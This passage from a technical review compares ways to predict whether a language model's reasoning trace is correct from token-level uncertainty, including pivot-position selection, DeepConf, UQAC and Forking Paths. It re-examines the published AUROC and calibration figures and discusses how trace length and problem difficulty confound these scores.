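| Zebra | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
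| QuALITY | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPQA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| **Average** | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Five positions give an average AUROC of 0.69, against 0.60 for the best whole-trace average, and the probe wins on every task except MuSR, where nothing beats chance by more than 0.02. The biggest gain is on MMLU, from 0.53 to 0.73. (The AIME figures deserve little weight. That test has 30 problems, and the model solves about 57% of them, so its AUROC compares roughly 17 right traces with 13 wrong ones, yet it counts as much in the average as tasks with up to 500 problems.)

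These are large gains, but the baselines use next-token uncertainty at all positions, while the probe score uses answer uncertainty at only five. The improvement could come from picking a few positions or from having a trained predictor of the answer, and the table can't separate the two. It lacks rows for answer entropy averaged over the whole trace and answer entropy at the last five positions. If the last five did as well as the selected five, a theory about pivots wouldn't be needed to explain the gains.

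There is some indirect evidence, because the probe did better with fewer positions. The main comparison gives these values:

| k | GSM8K | Zebra | MMLU | GPQA | Average over nine tasks, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

The last average appears to be wrong. The nine task values for *k* = 50 average 0.576, so the entry should be 0.58. The other averages match their rows to within rounding. A single misprinted task value is unlikely to explain the error, since it would have to be more than 0.5 too low. Only the original results can confirm which number is wrong.

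The correction is small, but it changes both the trend and the comparison with the baselines. With 0.64, the decline seems to level off after 20 positions, and the probe still beats every baseline at *k* = 50. With 0.58, the decline continues, and the probe does no better than plain next-token entropy and slightly worse than self-certainty.

This decline fits the pivot account, but it also fits the simpler one about the end of the trace. The trained model's QuALITY traces average 628 characters, perhaps 160 tokens, so 50 positions are almost a third of a typical trace. As *k* grows, the rule has to include positions from before the model had settled on an answer, where uncertainty poorly predicts whether the answer will be right.

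### Results with next-token uncertainty

The experiments on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B come closer to testing the barrel idea, because they compare the same measure computed over all positions and over only the most uncertain ones. Each cell below gives two AUROC values for Qwen3-32B, first for the whole trace and then for the 100 selected positions. The tasks do not include AIME.

| Task | Perplexity | Entropy | Self-certainty |
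|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.45 → 0.55 |
| MATH | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.70 | 0.82 → 0.90 |
| MuSR | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Zebra | 0.74 → 0.90 | 0.77 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| MMLU | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| QuALITY | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| GPQA | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.68 → 0.70 |
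| **Average** | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

Selection improves the result in 21 of the 24 comparisons. All three measures come from the same traces, so the comparisons aren't independent, but the pattern is regular enough that it probably isn't luck. The slides give the improvement in general metrics as "from 0.72 to 0.78", but those figures are true only of perplexity.

More than half of the gain for perplexity comes from GSM8K and Zebra. On Zebra, the choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of positions. Self-certainty averaged over the whole trace scores 0.92 there, compared with 0.90 for perplexity at 100 selected positions. No single measure is best on every dataset, though. On GSM8K, the same whole-trace self-certainty scores 0.45, which is worse than chance.

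Xu and colleagues say that selection "brings no negative impact using the selected k values". For Qwen3-32B, this is true for the averages but not for MATH, where the AUROC of entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.70, a bigger change than any of the improvements. The 0.70 doesn't look like a typo for 0.90, because it agrees with the printed average of 0.75. With 0.90, the average would have been 0.78.

A few odd traces could have caused this whole fall in AUROC. Qwen3-32B solves 97.7% of the MATH problems, and the test set has at most 500, so if each problem contributed one trace, only about 12 were wrong. AUROC is then the average, over those 12 traces, of the share of correct traces ranked above each one. If three wrong traces moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC would drop by 0.25.

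The same caution applies to results that support the hypothesis. Accuracy is 97.9% on GSM8K and 97.3% on QuALITY, so about 11 and 14 traces are wrong, respectively, and the tables have no confidence intervals. The evidence from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GPQA is more reliable because each task has dozens of wrong traces or more. On these tasks, the gains for perplexity and entropy are between 0.04 and 0.06.

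Perplexity loses only 0.01 on the same MATH traces with the same *k*, which is still odd because the two measures agree closely after selection everywhere else. They can select different tokens, though, and reading the dozen wrong traces by hand would probably explain the difference faster than further statistics.

The results for Qwen3-8B support the idea less. Selecting positions brings no improvement for self-certainty, and with *k* = 10 the average AUROC of perplexity falls from 0.77 to 0.74. This drop may not contradict the claim that selection does no harm, since that claim covers only "the selected k values". But it fits poorly with the barrel analogy, because if a chain's reliability depended on its few worst positions, the ten worst should be at least as informative as the average over all positions.

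### How few is a few?

Xu and colleagues stress that the average trace is longer than 7,000 tokens, which would make 100 positions about 1.4% of it. But the unit appears to be wrong, because they list trace lengths in characters, and those lengths average 7,072 for the eight tasks above.

The number of stored hidden states supports this. For Qwen3-32B, they kept 11 million per layer from the test traces. There were at most 5,530 traces, from eleven tasks with up to 500 problems each and one with 30, so a trace averaged about 2,000 tokens. This average counts only the first 16,384 tokens of the longest traces, which were cut off there. That is roughly four characters per token, a normal rate for English. An average trace therefore had about 1,800 tokens, and 100 positions were between 5% and 6% of it. On GSM8K, where traces average 1,678 characters, 100 positions were nearly a quarter.

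So the results support a milder claim than the one about a handful of pivots. Discarding the easy tokens, which are the large majority, seems to improve the score. This could happen even if no positions are decisive, because easy tokens add little besides noise about wording. Averaging the most uncertain 20% or 50% of tokens would help distinguish the two explanations. If the score were as good with half the trace as with 100 positions, the benefit would come from removing filler.

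The rule also doesn't account for why a position is uncertain. In the pencil example, with *k* = 1, negative log-likelihood selects "gives" and entropy selects "That". The result of the arithmetic, "42", ranks last by both measures. Calling the selected positions "reasoning pivots" assumes that what the model writes there can change the final answer, but the rule doesn't test this. Testing it would require trying other continuations from each position and seeing whether the answer changes. Xu and colleagues mention a method by Bigelow and colleagues that identifies pivot tokens by sampling, but they don't compare their positions with it.

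Some uncertain positions do relate to the reasoning. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) looked at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the traces of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, the model's confidence dropped at these words to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces contained more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right ones (the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.8). The gap was similar on GSM8K.

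If larger models behave the same way, a score built from the 100 most uncertain positions may work partly by counting hesitations. It would then depend more on how many weak positions there are than on how weak the worst one is. This could also explain why ten positions did worse than a hundred, though nobody has tested it.

Another weakness of a fixed *k* is that a longer trace has more chances to contain extreme values. Mallappa found that a related score, the lowest average confidence in any stretch of a trace, mostly measured the trace's length. That score comes from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which averages confidence over overlapping stretches to avoid relying on isolated tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues object to reducing a trace to one average and instead treat its uncertainty as a time series.

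### Choosing k

The best tested value of *k* was 5 for the probe on the 7B model, while the reported gains on Qwen3-32B use 100, and 10 made results worse on Qwen3-8B. There is no reason to expect one value to work everywhere. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose 100, and their tables report several values of *k* on the test problems themselves.

Choosing the best *k* from test results makes the method look better than it is. Suppose five values of *k* are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the five will exceed the true value by about 0.023 on average. Neighbouring values of *k* share most of their positions, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller. It is still large enough to matter when the reported gains are 0.03 to 0.06.

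The remedy is to choose *k* on problems that play no part in the final test:

1. Divide the problems, not the traces, into a development set and a test set, so that two attempts at one problem never end up on both sides.
2. On the development set, compute the score for a range of values, such as 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500, and for fixed shares of the trace, such as 5% and 20%. Include the whole trace as a candidate, so that the plain average can win.
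3. Compute the AUROC within each task and average over tasks. Resample the problems many times to see how much the average varies.
4. If several settings are within that variation of the best one, take the one closest to the plain average, which relies least on extreme tokens.
5. Fix the setting, run it once on the test set, and report its difference from the plain average with an interval.

The second step needs a rule for traces with fewer than *k* tokens. The obvious choice is to use all their positions, although this treats short and long traces differently.

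The hardest part is finding enough wrong traces. The development set in Xu and colleagues' probe-training data could be used, but it has at most 100 problems per task. A model that solves 97.7% of MATH problems gets about two out of 100 wrong, which is too few to determine a setting. At Qwen3-32B's test accuracies, the eight tasks together would supply about 114 wrong traces, about 71 of them from MuSR and GPQA. MuSR doesn't help here, because every score is close to chance on it whatever the value of *k*.

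Sampling several traces per problem helps by producing more wrong traces. Five attempts at each of the 100 MATH problems would produce about 12, but these might come from only three or four problems, so the resampling in step 3 has to treat each problem's traces as one unit. Using harder problems helps more, as long as they resemble the problems the score will be used on.

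## Other ways to summarise uncertainty along a trace

Methods based on pivot positions use the uncertainty at only a few tokens. Other methods use whole stretches of a trace, the way uncertainty changes from start to finish, or only the tokens that the answer seems to draw on. Some use a second model or generate more text. The studies use different models and questions, so the comparisons below are only between AUROCs from the same study.

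### Weak stretches and the end of the trace

In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues propose a method called DeepConf, which looks for long stretches where the model was unsure. It starts with a confidence value at each position $i$, computed from the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

As with self-certainty, higher values mean more confidence. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, $C_i$ would equal self-certainty plus a constant, $\log|\mathcal{V}|$, so DeepConf uses almost the same signal as self-certainty and differs mainly in how it combines the values across positions.

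It takes a moving average of $C_i$ over the last $n$ tokens, usually 2,048, and calls each average a group confidence. Fu and colleagues turn these values into a trace score in several ways:

- Lowest group confidence is the smallest of the moving averages.
- Bottom-10% group confidence is the mean of the lowest tenth of them.
- Tail confidence ignores the groups and averages $C_i$ over the last 2,048 tokens.

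A moving average responds to sustained drops in confidence. If one token's confidence drops from 15 to 5, the average over 2,048 tokens falls by only about 0.005, so a single uncertain token that pivot selection would keep has almost no effect on DeepConf's measure.

The window also has to suit the length of the traces. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B's traces averaged about 1,800 tokens, and for a trace that short, tail confidence is the same as the average over the whole trace. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64-token windows when it applied DeepConf to a small model on easier problems.

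Fu and colleagues tested their scores by voting. They generated 4,096 traces per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them. Then they kept the most confident 90% or 10% and counted the answers, weighting each by its confidence. Some of the resulting accuracies, in percent:

| Model and contest | Majority vote | Bottom-10%, keeping 90% | Bottom-10%, keeping 10% | Tail, keeping 90% | Tail, keeping 10% |
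|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 79.5 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Voting compares traces of the same problem, so a score can't improve the vote just by tracking how hard each problem is. This makes the gains for DeepSeek-8B more convincing. But strict filtering didn't help Qwen3-32B on HMMT, and it hurt GPT-OSS-120B. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong traces with high confidence. Each contest has only 30 problems, so even the largest gain, 14.3 points, is about four problems.

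It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from looking at weak stretches. Keeping 90% of the traces gives nearly the same accuracy as a majority vote. The main comparison uses the whole-trace average but doesn't filter by it, and filtering strictly by it might have produced some of the same gains.

DeepConf can also save tokens during generation. It completes 16 traces, sets a threshold from them, and stops any later trace whose moving average falls below that threshold. It stops sampling altogether once one answer has 95% of the vote. Compared with 512 full traces, the stricter version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher. Part of the saving comes from the 95% rule, which would also save tokens in an ordinary majority vote.

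### Learning what to look for

A fixed formula may discard useful information in the confidence values. To test this, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) trains a small convolutional network, NeuralConf, on the sequence of values. The network takes the last 2,048 values of $C_i$ and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It uses no text or hidden states, but training it requires traces labelled right or wrong.

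The experiments used 1,200 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 128 traces per question. For each benchmark, the training set had 600 questions (76,800 labelled traces) and the test set had 300.

NeuralConf ranked the test traces better than tail confidence did at every input length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. The effect on voting was small:

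| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.33% | 94.67% | 81.67% |
| Tail confidence, keeping 90% | 93.67% | 94.67% | 82.00% |
| Tail confidence, keeping 10% | 92.33% | 93.67% | 74.67% |
| NeuralConf | 94.07% | 94.93% | 82.40% |

With 300 test questions, NeuralConf beats the majority vote by about two questions on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. Keeping only 10% of the traces, which worked best for Fu and colleagues in most cases, lowered accuracy on all three. Liu and colleagues suspect the small number of traces is the reason, since 10% of 128 traces leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 from 512.

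When they gave the network only 64 tokens at a time, stretches near the end of the trace generally distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than earlier stretches did. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the positions their probe selects cluster near the end. But on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong options, both NeuralConf and tail confidence were only slightly better than chance with the 1.5B model. Both did better with a 7B model.

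### The shape of the whole curve

A trace whose uncertainty stays at 0.4 has the same average as one whose uncertainty falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.2. Grünefeld and colleagues use features that distinguish the two.

At each position, Grünefeld and colleagues compute three measures for each of two targets, the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. The first two measures are entropy and $p(1-p)$. The third is the squared length of the gradient of the target's probability with respect to all the model's parameters. A large value means that slightly different parameters would have given a noticeably different probability. They treat this third measure as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data could reduce.

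They then describe each curve with five numbers: its means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and $r^2$, which measures how closely the curve follows that line. The resulting 30 features form the uncertainty trace profile. A logistic regression trained on labelled traces weights these features.

The AUROCs below come from separate classifiers for each model and dataset. The "entropy only" column uses just the five features of next-token entropy. ProntoQA consists of small logic problems.

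| Model | GSM8K, full profile | GSM8K, entropy only | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, full profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
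| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile does well on GSM8K for every model, but on ProntoQA it is close to chance for two of the five. The profile also has an advantage in the comparison with self-certainty, because its classifier is trained on labelled traces from the same model and dataset, while self-certainty uses no labels.

The full profile takes a lot of compute because gradients require a backward pass through the model at every token for both targets. Entropy alone adds almost no compute and scores between 0.004 and 0.083 lower than the full profile on GSM8K, so it is worth trying first.

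Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K from the first 300 tokens. Three hundred tokens may not be very early, because a model that doesn't reason at length can finish many GSM8K problems in about that many.

It is less clear what the classifiers learn about the shape of the decline in uncertainty. The paper's abstract associates a steeper, less linear decline with correct traces, but its discussion associates a steeper, more linear one with incorrect traces. The detailed comparison mostly supports the abstract on slope, since uncertainty usually falls less in incorrect traces. The decline is more linear in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but in incorrect traces for the reasoning models, so a classifier trained on one kind of model could misclassify traces from another.

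### Tokens linked to the answer

Instead of asking where the model was uncertain, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, ask which tokens the answer depended on. Ideally, they would like to know how probable an answer $a$ is for a question $q$ across all the traces $r$ that the model could write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(a \mid q, r)\,P(r \mid q)$$

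There are far too many possible traces to compute this sum. Their method, UQAC, approximates it with a few tokens from one trace. To find them, it uses attention weights, which control how much information the model draws from each earlier token:

1. Start from the answer tokens and look at the attention weights on earlier tokens. Reduce the weights of the ten most recent tokens, which tend to be high whatever those tokens mean, and use only the 16 attention heads with the most concentrated weights.
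2. Keep up to three earlier tokens with the highest total weight.
3. Repeat from those tokens until the chain reaches the question.
4. From the chain, keep at most ten tokens whose last-layer outputs most resemble those of the answer.
5. Multiply the probabilities of these tokens and the answer. Then replace one token at a time with an alternative that had a probability above 0.01, and add up the results.

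The last step needs about seven versions on average, and the model can process them in parallel.

Li, Qiang and colleagues tested UQAC on nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They report AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. Each cell below gives AUROC and then ECE in percentage points. BBH is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

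| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.611 / 41.9 | 0.690 / 41.5 | 0.593 / 42.6 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 / 50.0 | 0.790 / 50.0 | 0.636 / 45.3 |
| Probability of the answer, given the trace | 0.607 / 48.4 | 0.739 / 43.7 | 0.661 / 38.1 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.664 / 28.9 | 0.795 / 15.8 | 0.795 / 31.6 |
| UQAC | 0.613 / 33.6 | 0.695 / 25.8 | 0.667 / 24.2 |

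UQAC has a much lower calibration error than the other scores that use one trace. On GSM8K and MATH, however, the probability of the whole response ranks traces better, which Li, Qiang and colleagues explain by the greater length of wrong responses. (The AUROC of self-consistency is identical for MATH and BBH, as is its printed spread, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

The calibration result is weaker than it looks because the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On such a set, scoring every answer 1 gives an ECE of 50, while scoring every answer 0.5 gives 0. A method can therefore lower its ECE just by moving high scores towards the middle. Multiplying token probabilities has this effect, since ten tokens at 0.95 give 0.60.

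An experiment in *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this suspicion. Li, Liu and colleagues kept the tokens UQAC had selected but replaced their probabilities with either the trace's mean token probability or a constant shared by all traces. On Qwen2.5 models, both replacements generally lowered the ECE. With a shared constant, the score depends only on how many tokens UQAC selected, so the calibration gain probably doesn't come from the tokens' probabilities.

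Attention seems to improve the ranking slightly. When Li, Qiang and colleagues skipped the attention steps on three small models and selected tokens by similarity alone, the average AUROC fell by 0.010 on GSM8K, 0.018 on MATH and 0.014 on BBH.

### Disagreement between two models

*Probability Is Not Enough* builds its own method on counting. A second model reads the finished trace and, at each position, produces its own next-token distribution. The method compares this distribution $Q$ with the first model's distribution $P$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

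$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53.

A position counts as a divergent token if its divergence exceeds a threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues set this threshold for each model family using 100 training problems. It is 0.50 for Qwen2.5, so the example just qualifies. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 per divergent token, down to 0.05 at ten or more, so a trace with four gets 0.59. A second version calculates confidence by raising the mean token probability to a power equal to the number of divergent tokens plus four.

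They tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems and report these averages:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard whole-trace scores | 0.727–0.738 | 32.7–42.4 |
| Divergent tokens, count only | 0.753 | 13.0 |
| Divergent tokens, with mean token probability | 0.808 | 13.2 |

The improvement in ranking is good evidence that disagreement carries information, although a longer trace also offers more places to disagree. The ECE figures need the same caution as UQAC's. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.1% of the MATH-500 problems and 12.6% of those in AIME 2024, yet its mean token probability has an ECE of about 45 on both. That only makes sense if the evaluation balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers. Given those solve rates, a typical confidence of 0.95 would be about 19 points too high on MATH-500 and more than 80 points too high on AIME. Anyone using these scores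 as probabilities has to check them against a model's actual success rate.

The method's main practical advantage is that it can work without access to the model that wrote the trace. Li, Liu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-V3.2 as a closed model and ran its traces through two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters. On four mathematics contests, the count's AUROC ranged from 0.679 to 0.787.

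When DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked to state its confidence as it wrote its traces, the stated confidence ranked its answers better than the count did, with AUROCs of 0.782 to 0.868 compared with 0.595 to 0.735. But the stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE of about 40. Raising the stated confidence to the power of the count plus a constant lowered the ECE to between 3.7 and 10.5.

The AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in that test. Raising every score to the same fixed exponent would lower them all without changing their ranking. Much of the calibration gain may therefore come from lowering the scores, and the count may add little.

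### Steps shared by several traces

*GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects uncertain positions within each reasoning step. It averages token uncertainty over short windows, then keeps either the most uncertain windows in the step, the first ones or the last ones. Selecting within each step prevents one long, uncertain step from supplying all the selected positions.

The rest of the method needs several traces, and Liang and colleagues recommend nine per problem. The model writes each trace as numbered steps. A smaller language model checks pairs of steps from different traces and merges two steps if each implies the other. This produces a graph that runs from the question through the different steps to the answers. The more the traces disagree, the wider the graph. The best-performing version passes the uncertainty of each step forward through the graph and adds it up at the end.

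For Qwen3-4B, this version had an AUROC of 0.866 on GSM8K, 0.801 on MATH-500 and 0.895 on AMC competition problems. Its lead over the 45 rival methods is probably smaller than it appears, because the sign of one baseline, Deg-J, was probably reversed. Deg-J has AUROCs of 0.327, 0.284 and 0.212 on the same sets, far worse than chance, but it does well on a different measure in the same table. With the sign corrected, its AUROCs would be 0.673, 0.716 and 0.789, still below GUT's.

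The ablation matters more for choosing a trace score. In the best version of GUT, leaving out the uncertainty of the steps made little difference, but leaving out the merging made the results much worse. GUT's success is therefore more informative about the value of comparing several traces than about which positions to select within one.

### Asking again for the answer

TrAC keeps one finished trace and prompts the model for the answer again, which takes fewer tokens than writing several traces. Self-consistency with eight samples means writing eight traces and checking how far their answers agree. At 1,800 tokens per trace, that takes 14,400 tokens, while one trace followed by eight answers of ten tokens each takes 1,880.

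In the sum above, repeated answers after one trace estimate $P(a \mid q, r)$ for that trace alone, while answers from separate traces estimate $P(a \mid q)$. Suppose a trace about 3 boxes of 14 pencils and 8 loose ones contains the line "3 × 14 = 45". The model may then answer 53 all eight times, but this agreement shows only that 53 follows from what it wrote. A new trace might get the multiplication right.

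Li, Qiang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Repeated answers to an unchanged prompt would estimate their "probability of the answer, given the trace". The AUROC of that probability was 0.057 lower than that of five-sample self-consistency on GSM8K and 0.056 lower on MATH. This isn't a direct test of TrAC, since a new request for the answer might lead the model to recheck its work.

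### Regenerating from a position

Like pivot selection, none of these scores tests whether a position affected the answer. Bigelow and colleagues' *Forking Paths* does so by regenerating the text:

1. Take a finished trace and choose a position.
2. List the tokens that had a reasonable probability there, including the one the model wrote.
3. For each of these tokens, keep the text before the position, insert the token, and let the model continue to a final answer many times.
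4. Compare how often each final answer occurs after the different tokens.

If the answers change with the token, the position is a fork. Bigelow and colleagues found that even punctuation marks can be forks.

The result can be the opposite of the one entropy gives. In the earlier sentence "That gives 42 pencils", entropy is much higher at "gives" than at "42". But replacing "gives" with "makes" would almost certainly leave the final answer at 50, while a model that replaced "42" with "32" and carried on would get 40.

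A position is a serious weak point only if a likely alternative leads to a different answer. The model would write "32" only 1% of the time, so this position adds at most one percentage point to the risk of a wrong answer. The regenerated continuations also include any corrections the model makes later.

The test takes far too much compute for routine use. In a trace of 1,800 tokens, a continuation from a random position averages about 900 tokens. Ten continuations for a single alternative at every position would take about 16 million tokens, and testing only 100 positions would still take 900,000. Ten continuations also give a noisy result, since the measured share of an answer that occurs half the time will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The test is best used on a small sample to check a score that needs little compute, for instance by counting how many of the 100 most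 uncertain positions are forks.

### When each method is a reasonable choice

| Method | What it keeps | What it needs | Extra cost | Reasonable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | The weakest stretches or the end | Next-token probabilities | Almost none per trace, but voting needs many traces | An operator already samples many long traces and wants to filter them or stop some early |
| NeuralConf | The order of the last 2,048 confidence values | Next-token probabilities and many labelled traces | Training a small network | Tens of thousands of labelled traces are available for the same model and task |
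| Uncertainty trace profile | Level, slope and linearity | Labelled traces, plus gradients for the full version | Almost none with entropy, high with gradients | Labels are available and the entropy version beats a plain average on held-out questions |
| UQAC | Up to ten tokens linked to the answer | Attention weights and last-layer outputs | About seven parallel passes | There is one trace from an open model, there are no labels, and a rough score is enough |
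| Divergent tokens | The number of strong disagreements | A second model, or two if the first is closed | One reading of the trace per extra model | The task is mathematics and the model's own probabilities are hidden |
| GUT | Steps that several traces share | Next-token probabilities and a model that compares steps | About nine traces and many comparisons | The reasoning has short, separate steps and there is a budget for several traces |
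| TrAC | One whole trace | The ability to ask again after the trace | A few short answers | Traces are expensive and the doubt is whether the answer follows from the text |
| Forking Paths | The effect of each tested position on the answer | The ability to continue from any position | Often hundreds of thousands of tokens per trace | A researcher wants to know which positions affect the outcome |

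## Separating uncertainty from length and difficulty

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. A trace score that rises with length will therefore rank traces by correctness fairly well, even if it measures nothing else.

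Difficulty is probably part of the reason, because hard questions take more steps and produce more mistakes. A trace score, like the correctness probes described earlier, may therefore be detecting hard questions instead of faulty reasoning.

### Length as a confidence signal

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, scored uncertainty only by the number of tokens in a trace, treating shorter traces as more reliable. They tested six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5 on ten datasets. On average, length came within 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC of the confidence that the models stated when asked. For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of length averaged 0.728 and ranged from 0.616 on graduate-level questions to 0.810 on trivia. For the four 32B models, the sum of length and stated confidence, each standardised first, beat both length alone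 and stated confidence alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

One possible cause is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. It usually divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B model with and without this division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with it and to 0.591 without it, so the division isn't necessary for the effect. Both gains are too small to explain a value like 0.728.

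Devic and colleagues also checked the effect of difficulty, using 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted into levels. Length still did better than chance within each level. But each level contains easier and harder problems, and, as they acknowledge, GPT-4o's ratings are only one way to measure difficulty.

Their preferred explanation involves "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" where the model's next-token entropy is high on average. Counting how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appear in a trace gave an average AUROC of 0.738 for OpenThinker2-32B, about the same as using the trace's length. However, longer traces contain more words of every kind, and the median correlation between this count and length was above 0.8 for two of the models. The count therefore can't separate hesitation from length, although a rate per thousand tokens might.

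Devic and colleagues believe that length becomes informative only after reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this after comparing Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, along with four other models. On open-ended mathematics, length predicted correctness about equally well with and without reasoning. But Althoubi reproduced the earlier results on multiple-choice questions, and attributes the difference to the answer format. This is plausible because an ordinary model also writes out its working for a mathematics problem. *SELFDOUBT* adds that length is an inconsistent confidence signal across models, so its value has to be measured for each one.

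### How a fixed k lets length into the score

With a fixed *k*, a longer trace has more chances to contain extreme values, which raises the average of its *k* most uncertain positions. The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose the token entropies are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The probability that an entropy exceeds $t$ is then $e^{-t}$, so about $k$ of $n$ tokens exceed the threshold where $e^{-t} = k/n$, which is $t = \ln(n/k)$. With an exponential distribution, values above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average. The expected average of the top *k* is therefore

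$$E[\text{top-}k\text{ mean}] \approx 1 + \ln\frac{n}{k}$$

| Tokens in the trace | Top 100 | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

If every right trace had 1,000 tokens and every wrong one had 2,000, the top-100 scores would average 3.3 and 4.0. The standard deviation around each average is only about 0.14, so the score would separate right from wrong almost perfectly. Keeping a fixed percentage of the tokens removes this effect of length, because $n/k$ is then the same for every trace.

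This example illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate its size in real traces, where most token entropies are close to zero, neighbouring ones are correlated, and none can exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The effect there could be much smaller, but it would go in the same direction.

Xu and colleagues don't report a length baseline or a length-controlled result with their main comparisons, so part of the gain from selecting 100 positions may come from length. For their probe score, however, length would reduce performance if wrong traces are longer. The score keeps the *lowest* answer entropies, and a longer trace has more chances of a very low value, which would make it look more reliable.

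### Four checks, in order

The easiest check is to compute the AUROC of the token count on the same traces as a baseline. If the new score doesn't beat it, the token count is the simpler choice. If it does, the next step is to test whether the score adds anything to length by fitting one logistic regression on length alone and another on both length and the score, then comparing them on held-out questions.

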